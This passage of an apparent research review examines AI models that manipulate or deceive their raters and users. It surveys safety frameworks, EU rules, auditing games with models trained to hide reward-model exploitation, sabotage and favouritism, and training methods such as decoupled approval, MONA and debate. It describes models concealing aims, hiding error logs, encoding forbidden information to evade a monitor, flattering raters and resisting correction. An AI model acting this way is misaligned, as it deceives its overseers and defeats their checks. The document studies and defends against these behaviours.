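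Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026) still labels the manipulation level exploratory. A model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in identified high-stakes contexts, and additional severe harm is reasonably likely to result. Before releasing such a model to the public, the company would have to make a documented case that its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The framework also recommends stronger protection against theft of the model, but not the most burdensome measures, because manipulation causes harm slowly and society can defend itself.

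The framework doesn't give a number for "substantially". A trial can show that a model multiplies people's odds of switching funds by 3.4, but someone still has to judge whether that effect is substantial. An ethical trial also can't show harm on a severe scale, so that part of the definition will always require extrapolation. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework more generally for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability.

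Akbulut and colleagues point to public documents in which other companies also address the subject: Meta's model card for Llama 3, a 2024 Anthropic study of how persuasive its models were, and OpenAI's Model Spec of December 2025, which describes how its models should behave. These documents differ from a threshold, which commits a company in advance to act on a result.

### European rules

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act is binding law. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes the prohibition, which covers subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The techniques must have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, and they must cause significant harm or be likely to. The word "effect" matters for trained systems because a company may not have intended the distortion. It is less clear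 how "purposefully" applies to a habit that a model picked up in training.

According to the Act's explanatory text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the prohibition also covers techniques that people notice but can't control or resist. It could therefore apply even when people suspect an ulterior motive, as some participants did, though neither experiment comes close to showing significant harm.

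The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to comply with other parts of the Act. Signatories must assess four named risks, including harmful manipulation, which means the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour "by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". The Code lists both the capability and the tendency to manipulate as sources of risk, much as the DeepMind trials separate efficacy from propensity. Under the Code, developers should also show that their test results hold outside the test environment, which is the trials' weakest point.

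Signatories are still working out what to test. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a taskforce discussed how to define realistic scenarios, such as ones involving chatbots. At its next meeting, on 17 July 2026, the taskforce discussed how information about models' behaviour in real use could complement tests before release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

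### Models that manipulate their own raters

These rules mainly protect the public from a finished product, rather than the annotators who judge a model's answers during training or the professionals who check its work. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) describes a study of 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. When the consultants challenged an AI's analysis, it tended to defend the analysis with more appeals to credibility, logic and emotion instead of reconsidering. If an annotator gives in to such pressure and approves a wrong answer, training will reinforce both the answer and the pressure tactics.

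Google DeepMind's manipulation level doesn't cover a model that misleads its annotators on its own, because the framework treats manipulation as misuse, in which a malicious person exploits the model. Even if a model did reach the level, the framework requires safeguards against misuse only before external release. It exempts internal use and further development, including the stage when annotators do their work.

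The closest provision is a separate level for stealth and situational awareness. It applies to models that can reason about their situation and get around basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out that they would significantly undermine human control. This could include a model that plans how to fool its raters, but probably not one that has only learned through trial and error to write wrong answers that sound right.

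Article 5 has a different gap. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) explains that the Act doesn't apply to research, development or testing before a system reaches the market, except real-world testing. Article 5 therefore appears not to protect paid annotators during training. Users who rate a released chatbot are better protected because the product is already on the market. If a model used the same tactic on both groups, the law would prohibit it only for users, and only if significant harm was likely.

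The Code comes closest to covering raters, but under loss of control rather than manipulation. A team of annotators is hardly a large population, and although testers whose verdict decides a release could be called "high-stakes decision-makers", the definition of manipulation seems aimed at political and similar targets. The Code requires signatories to assess loss of control and lists deception among its possible causes. It defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, including behaviour that undermines oversight. A model that regularly convinces its annotators that wrong answers are right fits that definition, whether or not it plans to.

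Testing whether an AI manipulates its raters would require a trial in which the raters are the participants and the researchers know the right answers. Wen and colleagues ran one, comparing how often evaluators accepted a model's wrong answers before and after the model was trained. The framework, Article 5 and the Code do not specifically require developers to make that comparison.

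## Inspecting a model for hidden exploitation of its grader

A developer can also examine a trained model directly for signs that it exploits its grader. Researchers test how well this works by running auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden aim and others try to discover it.

### A model with a hidden aim

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave four teams a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that they had trained to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal this. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Anthropic researchers made it. They first trained it on synthetic documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate and penalising health advice that recommends seeing a doctor. They then fine-tuned it on responses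 written under a special prompt, and used reinforcement learning to teach it to exploit the biases and hide its aim.

One of the supposed biases is that reward models give extremely low scores to responses admitting that flaws in RLHF may have shaped a model's behaviour. A model that aims for high scores therefore has an incentive to conceal any such influence.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered the aim. Behavioural tests, searches of the training data and analysis of the model's internal features all helped. Some behavioural tests used situations that the concealment training had not covered. For example, an auditor can have the model write the user's next message or complete a sentence that describes the assistant from the outside. The first method revealed something about reward-model biases in 1.2% of samples, and the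 second in 11.4%.

Auditors use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many patterns, called features, only a few of which are active at once. They work out what each feature represents by looking at the text that activates it.

The hidden aim concerned the gap between $R^{\text{train}}$ and $R^{\text{human}}$, since few people would rate a salad dressing higher for containing chocolate. The game therefore tested whether auditors can find an aim directed at a grader, but not whether they can tell when a model is fooling people.

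### A public copy

In December 2025, Sheshadri and colleagues released a copy of this model based on Llama 3.3 70B. They used direct preference optimisation instead of reinforcement learning. This method trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, without a separate reward model. They counted a response as better if it exploited more of the biases that applied to it. After this stage, the model also exploited five biases they had left out more often than before, so it had learned something more general than the specific behaviours that were rewarded.

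Another test measured whether the models would exploit a bias they had never encountered. Each model read some news articles, one of which mentioned a preference, for example for bullet points. The article attributed this preference either to reward models or to someone else, such as a mathematician. A model that aims to please reward models should adopt the preference more readily when the article attributes it to them. During training, the difference in adoption between the two versions grew by 11 percentage points in the original Claude model but only slightly in the Llama copy, with largely overlapping margins of error. The copy may therefore be closer to a collection of habits than to a model that plans how to score well.

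Before its concealment training, the copy readily explained its behavior. When a user asked why it had also written a percentage as odds, it cited a bias in reward models. After the training, it described the odds as a flexible way to express probabilities. Confessions fell to almost zero, and the two methods that had worked on the original model failed on the copy.

The researchers then examined the copy with a publicly available sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary Llama. One feature activated wherever the model exploited a bias, whether by recommending a film or by adding needless decimal places. It also activated on the documents that described the biases. This suggests the habits share a mechanism. However, in ordinary Llama the feature responds mainly to technical text such as chemistry, and the researchers already knew what they were looking for. They did not run a new auditing game,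 so they are unsure whether the feature would have led a team to the hidden aim.

### AI agents as auditors

People can't play the same auditing game twice, because they already know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead used AI agents that could chat with the original model, search its training data and inspect its features. A single agent found the hidden aim 13% of the time. Agents often fixated on an early hypothesis, and combining the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. The data search and the tools for inspecting features were essential. The researchers had developed the agents on this game, so the success rates may be lower on other models.

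A newer tool puts a model's internal activity into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe the activity and another to reconstruct it from the description. The first model received a higher reward when the reconstruction was more accurate. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes using the tool in the same kind of auditing game, again with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to the news site Noqta, agents with the tool found the hidden motivation 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for the baselines.

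AuditBench covers a wider range of cases, with 56 versions of Llama that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. An agent may make ten guesses at each version's behaviour. Agents that could only chat with the model succeeded 35.5% of the time. Agents with the best tool, which has another model write many pieces of text for the target to continue, succeeded 58% of the time. Tools for reading or altering internal activity raised the average from 40% to 47% on models that had received weaker concealment training on documents. On models with stronger concealment training, agents with these tools did slightly worse than agents without them.

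Some of the failures may be due to the benchmark. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) found that only seven of the 13 AuditBench models it screened showed their stated behaviour in more than half of the relevant situations and clearly more often than an ordinary Qwen model.

*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an add-on trained to make a model describe behaviours it has learned. Agents using it succeeded on 59% of AuditBench attempts. Applied to the Llama copy of the original model, it revealed 16 of the 52 behaviours, but the copy never stated that it was trying to get high scores from a reward model. An auditor would have learned about some of the odd behaviours but not their common cause.

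Anthropic has also tested the kind of audit it runs before releasing a model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) prepared five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They trained three of them to sabotage the company's work but did not train them to hide it. A researcher working with an automated auditor classified all five correctly within two hours. The automated auditor alone identified only one of the three saboteurs.

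The automated auditor had given high scores to most of the incriminating transcripts, but averaging and summarising thousands of conversations hid them. The researcher found them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. A chatbot that harms 2% of its users could escape notice in the same way, so auditors should read the worst transcripts as well as check the average.

### Reading a model's picture of its user

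One of the AuditBench models gives researchers at Anthropic only positive feedback and behaves normally with everyone else. Agents that could only chat with the model rarely noticed this, and none of the tools for inspecting its internals helped. But when a tool made the model write users' messages, it wrote messages in which users said they worked at Anthropic. This led the agents to discover the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Both versions had received the weaker concealment training.

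The second result is encouraging because Sheshadri and colleagues trained that version to predict only the assistant's side of example conversations. RLHF also trains a model only on its own responses, so a similar method might reveal which users an approval-trained model treats differently.

Auditors could also try to read directly what a model infers about its user. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used language models to write conversations with users of a given age, gender, education or economic status. The researchers ended each conversation with an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained simple classifiers to identify the trait from a Llama 2 model's internal activity at that point. The best classifiers were right about 94–98% of the time on conversations held back for testing.

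The researchers also altered the activity to represent a different kind of user. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model initially suggested both direct and connecting flights. After they set the user's economic status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights. For each trait, they compared answers to 30 questions for contrasting users. GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the users for 93–100% of the questions.

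The classifiers' accuracy may be weaker evidence than it looks. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) re-examined four influential claims based on such classifiers, including the claim that models represent their users' demographics. Some held up, but the input text alone largely explained others. If a user mentions their grandchildren, a classifier may do well because traces of those words remain in the activity. The Hawaii answer is better evidence that such information can affect a reply, because the question stayed the same. But it doesn't show how much the model relies on that information when nobody alters it.

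Explicit cues can also make the task too easy. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained classifiers on prompts that stated or strongly implied a user's traits. These classifiers scored 0.98–0.99 out of 1 on similar prompts, but only 0.39–0.43 on natural conversations. The paper's own method starts from natural conversations, asks the model multiple-choice questions about the user, and learns a short code that reproduces the model's answers. Classifiers reading this code scored 0.66–0.68 on natural conversations.

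Researchers can also use the code to change how the model represents its user. In one Llama model, this switched 78% of the answers about the chosen trait, but also 37% of those about other traits, so researchers can't be certain that one trait caused a change in behaviour. When they changed a user's apparent intent, the models became more or less likely to answer the same harmful request.

This would allow a stricter version of the comparison between the two Mateos, which tests for targeted treatment. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a test in which auditors alter a model's internal representation of gender or race in small steps and observe whether its decisions change. A developer could do the same with "depends on the chatbot" or "easily led" and check whether a therapy chatbot starts to encourage harmful habits. This could reveal targeting based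 on subtle cues that a tester wouldn't think to include in a profile.

A test of vulnerability might miss a chatbot that targets people by an unrelated trait, as in the favourite-colour experiment. A detailed picture of the user isn't suspicious in itself, because a good tutor needs to know what a student finds difficult. The test has to show that the reply becomes worse for the user.

### What each kind of evidence can show

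Suppose a chatbot tells the nervous speaker to skip her rehearsal and she gives it a thumbs-up. An auditor could examine four kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | What the chatbot told her and what it left out | What it would have told someone else, and any reasoning it didn't write down |
| The same message from different users | Whether the advice depends on who asks | Differences based on traits that nobody varied |
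| Her rating after the presentation, or after learning what the reply left out | Whether her approval survives better information | How the chatbot won her approval, and any harm she never discovers |
| Internal features | What the chatbot represents about her or its grader, and whether altering this changes the advice | Whether the advice misled her |

Transcripts are the easiest evidence to collect, but those from tests may be unrepresentative if the model recognises that it is being tested. Noqta reports that during an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used a tool that describes the model's internal activity and found unspoken signs of such recognition in 16% of tests involving destructive code. Anthropic found them in less than 1% of real conversations from users who had agreed to share their data. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that some reasoning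 never appears in the text, so reading the model's written reasoning may not help.

A later rating is the most direct evidence of whether the user's judgement failed. In the shopping experiment, buyers' ratings fell once they learned what they had bought. Nobody could have established this from the transcripts or the model's internal features. But a low later rating may also be due to bad luck. The speaker could rehearse thoroughly, still perform badly and blame the chatbot, so the developer needs to compare ratings from similar users who received different advice.

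To show that approval training caused the behaviour, the developer would also have to run these checks on the model from before that training.

### Why planted behaviour may be easier to find

The auditing games may make these methods look more effective than they are, because researchers trained the behaviour into the models deliberately. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such narrow training changes a small, interpretable part of a model's internal activity, whereas behaviour that emerges during ordinary training may be more spread out.

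Planting a behaviour also leaves other clues. Some of the AuditBench models learned their behaviour from documents that described it, and a model trained to reproduce such documents may repeat their contents. On document-trained models with the weaker concealment training, the text-continuation tool raised the agents' success rate to 87%. The average across all tools was 51% for these models, compared with 22% for models that had learned from example conversations and received the stronger concealment training.

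A model can learn to exploit its grader through approval training without any document that describes the exploitation. The training data may consist of thousands of ratings, each of which looks reasonable. Searching that data, which was essential for the agents in the original game, would then turn up no description. Auditors in a game also know that there may be something to find, and the organisers can tell them whether they are right.

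*How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes that a test model's text and internal activity should both be free of obvious artificial signals. Its comparison of earlier work lists no such check for Anthropic's 2025 model.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested interpretability tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. An AI agent looked for unexpected responses to mostly real user prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, a Gemma model misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". A second agent then tried to predict whether an edit like this would change the response. Sparse autoencoders and two tools that describe a model's internal activity in words had helped in earlier auditing games, but none improved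 the second agent's predictions.

This supports the concern about planted behaviour but doesn't prove it, because the task was different too. Agents in the auditing games had to discover an unknown behaviour, while here they knew the behaviour and had to predict what would change it. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) suggests that a model's activity may contain little information about what it would have done with a different prompt. If so, the tools would struggle to predict the effects of edits even for planted behaviour.

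Planted behaviour can also be harder to find, because researchers train their test models to resist questioning. The chatbots trained on simulated ratings were not taught to do this, and some openly wrote plans to leave out a drug's dangers. A model that exploits its raters out of habit may do nothing to hide it. But the habit may have no clear internal representation, which is one possible reason the probe failed on Wen and colleagues' model.

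Tools for examining a model's internal activity have produced at least one relevant finding in a model that nobody had deliberately given a hidden aim. Bazzani and Mossing report that, during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers found cases where the model appeared to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its response mentioned. One would look for this kind of evidence in Cotra's scenario, where a model predicts how its raters will react. But descriptions of internal activity often contain false claims, and a model can think about a grader without exploiting it. Bazzani and Mossing also don't say whether the supposed grader was a person or a program.

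The chatbots trained on simulated ratings would be a useful target for the next auditing game. Training them for approval produced false bookings that nobody had specified, and the researchers know what the chatbots learned to do. The researchers could give auditors several of these chatbots, along with versions from before the training, and measure how often the auditors identify both the harmful behaviour and the users it affects.

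## Training methods that remove the reward for influencing the rater

Besides auditing for exploitation that training has already produced, developers could change the training so that a model gains nothing by influencing its raters. Most proposals of this kind come from theoretical work on systems that can affect their own reward. They protect fairly well against slow influence, such as making a user dependent over several weeks, but much less well against a single answer that immediately persuades the rater.

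### Systems that can affect their own reward

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) used diagrams of causes and effects to work out when a system has an incentive to interfere with the process that produces its reward. However capable the system becomes, it can have an incentive to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to its reward. Such a chain alone doesn't prove that the incentive exists.

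They distinguish two kinds of tampering: changing the function that turns information into reward, and falsifying the information that the function receives. A self-driving car that exploits a GPS bug to appear to have arrived would be falsifying information. With a human rater, the first kind means changing what the rater values, and the second means misleading the rater about what happened, as the robot that only seemed to grasp an object did.

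In one example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The designer wants diamonds in the goal area, but the reward function initially rewards rocks. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on two other squares that change the function directly. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent steps on these squares so that the function rewards both rocks and diamonds, then collects both.

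One remedy is to have the agent score its plans with its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by arranging a more generous one for later. However, this can lead the agent to resist correction. Suppose its current function rewards collecting rocks, and the user wants to correct it to reward collecting diamonds. If the agent takes into account that the correction would change its future behaviour, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If its planning ignores that effect, it has no reason to seek or resist the correction, and it ends up collecting diamonds. Another remedy is to reward the agent according to the feedback the user would have given if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy.

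Ordinary RLHF with a frozen reward model has some of the first remedy's protection, because the raters have already made their choices and nothing the policy writes during training can influence those choices. A company loses this protection if it keeps collecting ratings from the users its chatbot talks to. Even a frozen model keeps any mistakes the raters made, and Everitt and colleagues say that their methods leave open the problem of specifying a good reward.

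### Raters who see only part of what happened

Even a careful rater can give mistaken ratings. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who judge sensibly but can't see everything the system did. These raters estimate how well things went from what they can see, and RLHF then trains the system to maximise that estimate.

Lang and colleagues define two ways this can go wrong, both compared with the truly best policy. In *deceptive inflation*, a policy looks better to the rater and makes the rater overestimate its results more. In *overjustification*, a policy reduces the rater's underestimation but achieves less, because it spends effort on making a good impression. Their example of overjustification is a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work in detail, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

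In one of their examples, an assistant installs software while the rater reads a log. Installing a driver is worth 1 point. The assistant can then try to install a second package, which is worth 10 points if it works and −5 if it fails. It can also suppress error messages, but a hidden failure scores 1 point lower. Suppose the second package installs successfully half the time. If only the driver appears in the log, the rater thinks it equally likely that the assistant stopped there (1 point in total) or hid a failure (−5 in total), and so values the log at the average, −2.

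| What the assistant does | True average | Average as it appears to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Tries the second package and reports errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries the second package and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stops after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 |

Hiding errors is worse than reporting them, but the rater scores it a full point higher, so RLHF teaches the assistant to hide them. This is deceptive inflation, and it happens even though the rater is already quite suspicious. Honest reporting would score higher only if the rater were more than 83% sure that a log that shows no errors means a hidden failure.

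Making the rater more suspicious can cause overjustification, so it isn't a complete answer. Suppose that the second package installs only 10% of the time, so the assistant should stop after installing the driver. If the rater is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure, stopping appears to be worth −4.4. Trying openly appears to be worth −2.5, which is its true value. RLHF therefore trains the assistant to attempt an installation that will probably fail, just to show that it isn't hiding a failure.

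Lang and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. If what happened fully determines what the rater sees, then any policy that is best under RLHF but not truly best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The failed bookings in the experiments with simulated users closely fit this description.

If developers knew exactly what the rater believes on seeing each log, they could account for this when fitting the reward. This led to the truly best policy in three of four small tests, although the researchers attributed one of the successes to luck. It failed in the example in the table because the ratings didn't contain enough information to determine the reward. The theory also assumes that the system can't directly control what the rater observes. This leaves out a central problem with chatbots, which often tell the user how things went.

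### Whose preferences count

In the installation example, the rater has fixed values but incomplete information. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers what to do when the system can also change what a person wants.

They imagine a recommender system that can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them, so the first one earns −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one earns 100. The total is back to zero after two steps, so over three or more steps, converting Bob is the best policy for a system that adds up his satisfaction at each moment and maximises the total. The original Bob would want the system never to show him such material, even if he came to like it, while the converted Bob would want it always to do so.

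Carroll and colleagues compared eight answers to the question of whose judgement the system should satisfy:

| Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Converting someone can pay off later |
| The person at the end | Any influence is acceptable if the person ends up approving |
| The person at the start | Locks in views they might have outgrown |
| The person as they would have become without the system | Rules out helping them to improve beyond that |
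| The person at each moment, if the system leaves the development of their preferences alone | Often permits only inaction |
| The person now, ignoring the future | Some influence, such as clickbait, pays off at once |
| One version of the person, chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to choose |
| Every possible version, none worse off than without the system | Often permits only inaction |

They compare standard RLHF to the second answer, because raters judge a response after reading it.

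Satisfying a person's original preferences can also go wrong. Carroll and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he was.

They conclude that there may be no straightforward solution, though they note that people often manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of changing preferences. Many cases of exploitation can also be recognised without one. For example, a customer wouldn't want to arrive at a restaurant that has no record of their booking, however their preferences had changed. The difficulty is greatest with AI companions, AI therapists and political conversations, where the person may sincerely endorse the influence afterwards.

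### Rating actions that the system did not take

Some training methods try to remove the incentive to influence the rater without deciding whose preferences are right. A useful test is whether a method removes the reward for telling a nervous speaker that she is a natural and can skip her rehearsal. That reply wins her approval as soon as she reads it and involves no long-term plan.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the overseer rate a different action from the one the system carries out. At each step, the system draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out the first, the overseer rates the second, and training adjusts the probability of the second.

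Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent can work, which deserves a rating of 1, or tamper with the rating device, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next rating. If the overseer rates the action the agent takes, tampering gets 10 and working gets 1. Now suppose the overseer instead rates a second action, drawn independently of the one the agent takes, and the agent tampers half the time. Half of all ratings then have 10 added to them, whichever action is being rated. Working averages 6 and tampering averages 5, so working still rates one point higher, as it deserves to. Uesato and colleagues prove that the added points cancel out in this way whenever tampering raises all ratings equally.

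They tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The agent's feedback was stored as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push. A neural network trained on the true rewards served as the overseer and did not penalize tampering. Where the table gives two figures, each is for a different learning algorithm.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average score on the real task |
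|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 26% / 18% | 9.5 / 13.4 |
| Approval of a separate action | 12% / 6% | 11.9 / 13.7 |
| Rewards the agent couldn't affect | 6% | 14.8 |

The biggest improvement came from replacing future rewards with approval of the immediate action. Agents trained this way didn't go looking for the blocks, but they still moved any they came across while collecting apples. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. Some of the rest is probably accidental, since agents with no reason to tamper disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes.

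The penalty failed because the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, which the detector missed. The filters on simulated thumbs-up ratings had a similar weakness.

The better of the two decoupled agents scored only 7% less than the agent with protected rewards. Human overseers would find the method harder, though, because they would have to judge actions whose results they never see. Training also took around 100 million steps, far too many for people to rate.

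In a chatbot, decoupling could help with influence that raises every rating, such as making a lonely user fond of the assistant. Unlike a thumbs-up on a single reply, a comparison of two replies already gives some of this protection, because a good mood that raises both scores equally doesn't change which reply the rater prefers.

Decoupling doesn't help with the reply to the nervous speaker. A rater has to read a reply to rate it, so a persuasive reply raises its own rating even if the chatbot never sends it to anyone else. In the invented example, an action that adds 10 only to its own rating earns 10 with or without decoupling. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee fails for "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise the feedback on themselves in particular.

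### Rewarding a forecast instead of the outcome

At Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, also restricted the system to short-term rewards, but they addressed plans that take several steps. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, training credits an action with the rewards that follow it. If $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$, the action at that step is trained to maximise

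$$r_i+\gamma r_{i+1}+\gamma^2 r_{i+2}+\dots$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. MONA replaces everything after the first term with a judge's forecast of how useful the action will be:

$$r_i+r_i^{A}$$

The system can still learn to act with the future in mind, but only in ways whose value the judge can see beforehand. Suppose a chatbot could win higher ratings next month by making a user dependent on it. Ordinary training on rewards from the whole period would reinforce the replies that led to those ratings. MONA would reinforce them only if they earned enough immediate reward or if the judge thought dependence was a good idea.

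Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then a program to pass them. It received one reward based on whether the tests were correct and a second based on how many of them the program passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial, which made the second reward easy to earn. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the programs were better. This pattern appeared across ten training runs for each method.

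The second setting was a loan application. The model first rewrote the application without the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The model then used only the rewritten text to decide whether to grant the loan. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

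After ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet it received almost no penalties. It had learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary. For example, it described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with more doubt. With MONA, its score rose only to about the level possible without nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

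The third was a grid where an agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the game once it detected a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box so that they could score with both, but the MONA agent did not.

The forecast has to be independent of what happens. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers replaced the judge's opinion with the result that a frozen copy of the model achieved when it finished the task. The hidden signals returned because a summary that leaked the nationality now led to a better result.

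MONA also blocks good plans that the judge doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. They intend MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate, and don't recommend it for current systems, where they think monitoring for misbehaviour is a better first step.

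They also say that MONA can't prevent sycophancy. A reply that flatters the user is a single step, and both parts of its reward arrive at once. The forecast may also give the chatbot a second thing to exploit. If the chatbot persuades the judge that skipping the rehearsal will leave the speaker calmer and more natural, both her immediate rating and the judge's forecast go up.

How well MONA works also depends on what counts as a step. If developers treat a whole conversation as one step, the chatbot can still learn to wear the user down over 20 messages. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the judge can evaluate accurately.

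Short horizons can also cause harm. Carroll and colleagues show this with clickbait, which attracts clicks now but reduces trust later. A system that plans further ahead has a reason to avoid clickbait, but one trained with MONA learns to avoid it for that reason only if the judge predicts the loss of trust and rates clickbait lower.

### A second model that argues the other side

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, is more directly relevant to persuasive answers. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a judge who may know less than either of them decides which is right. The verdict is the reward in training. A model that makes a misleading argument risks losing, because its opponent can win by exposing it.

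Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, where a single model argues for one answer and responds to the judge's questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises three earlier sets of experiments with human and AI judges. When the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, judges were less accurate with consultancy than with debate. Many of the human judges' mistakes arose because the consultant withheld the relevant evidence, which an opponent in a debate can bring up.

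*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) includes tests with GPT-4o and a small Qwen model as judges of claims about Covid and the climate. A consultant who was right improved the judges' accuracy more than a debate did, but one who was confidently wrong reduced it sharply. Debate was safer, especially for the weaker judge. If a developer can't tell beforehand which answers are wrong, it is reasonable to give up the larger gain from a correct consultant for that safety.

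However, debate doesn't make judges reliable. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares judges' answers before and after a debate to avoid crediting the debate with what they already knew.

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| People, on related topics | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
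| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |

People improved a lot on the debated questions but were still wrong more than 40% of the time. The gain on related topics could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.2 improved, while Claude Sonnet 4 seems to have got worse, though that result narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance.

Even a modest gain in judges' accuracy could matter in training. Suppose each judgement is a choice between one right answer and one wrong answer, with the same success rate every time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if judges are right 41.3% of the time, the wrong answer's reward is 0.35 higher than the right answer's. If they are right 57.6% of the time, the right answer's reward is 0.31 higher, so training would make true answers more common instead of false ones.

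The calculation treats the judges' success rate as fixed, but training the debaters can lower it. Each debater earns reward by winning, so it learns whatever sways the judge, including tricks that its opponent can't rebut convincingly. Some of the judge's weaknesses partly cancel out because both sides can exploit them. If the judge favours long arguments, for example, both debaters will write long ones. A weakness that mostly helps the wrong side, such as a preference for simple stories when the truth is complicated, will not cancel out.

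*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) lists known biases of AI judges towards answers in a certain position, longer answers and their own output, and notes that all of them are relevant to debates. It also describes a related method, the prover–verifier game, in which a model learns to write solutions that a small verifier can check. This method rewards reasoning that is easy to follow, which helps a rater but doesn't guarantee that the conclusion is true.

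Debate works at least partly in the example of the nervous speaker. An opponent could point out that the flattering reply gives no reason to think she is ready, and that she would lose little by practicing for an hour. An annotator who read both sides would probably reject the flattery. The speaker herself might still accept it if she wants permission to skip the rehearsal more than she wants advice.

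Debate requires at least two models to write arguments for every judgement, and judges need time to read them. It is also less practical with users than with annotators, since few users would read two opposing arguments before pressing a thumbs-up button.

### Waiting for the consequences

Another way to catch a persuasive answer is to ask for the rating later, after the rater has seen a real or simulated outcome of the advice. The shopping assistant paper proposes training on such ratings. The nervous speaker, for example, would give her rating after the presentation.

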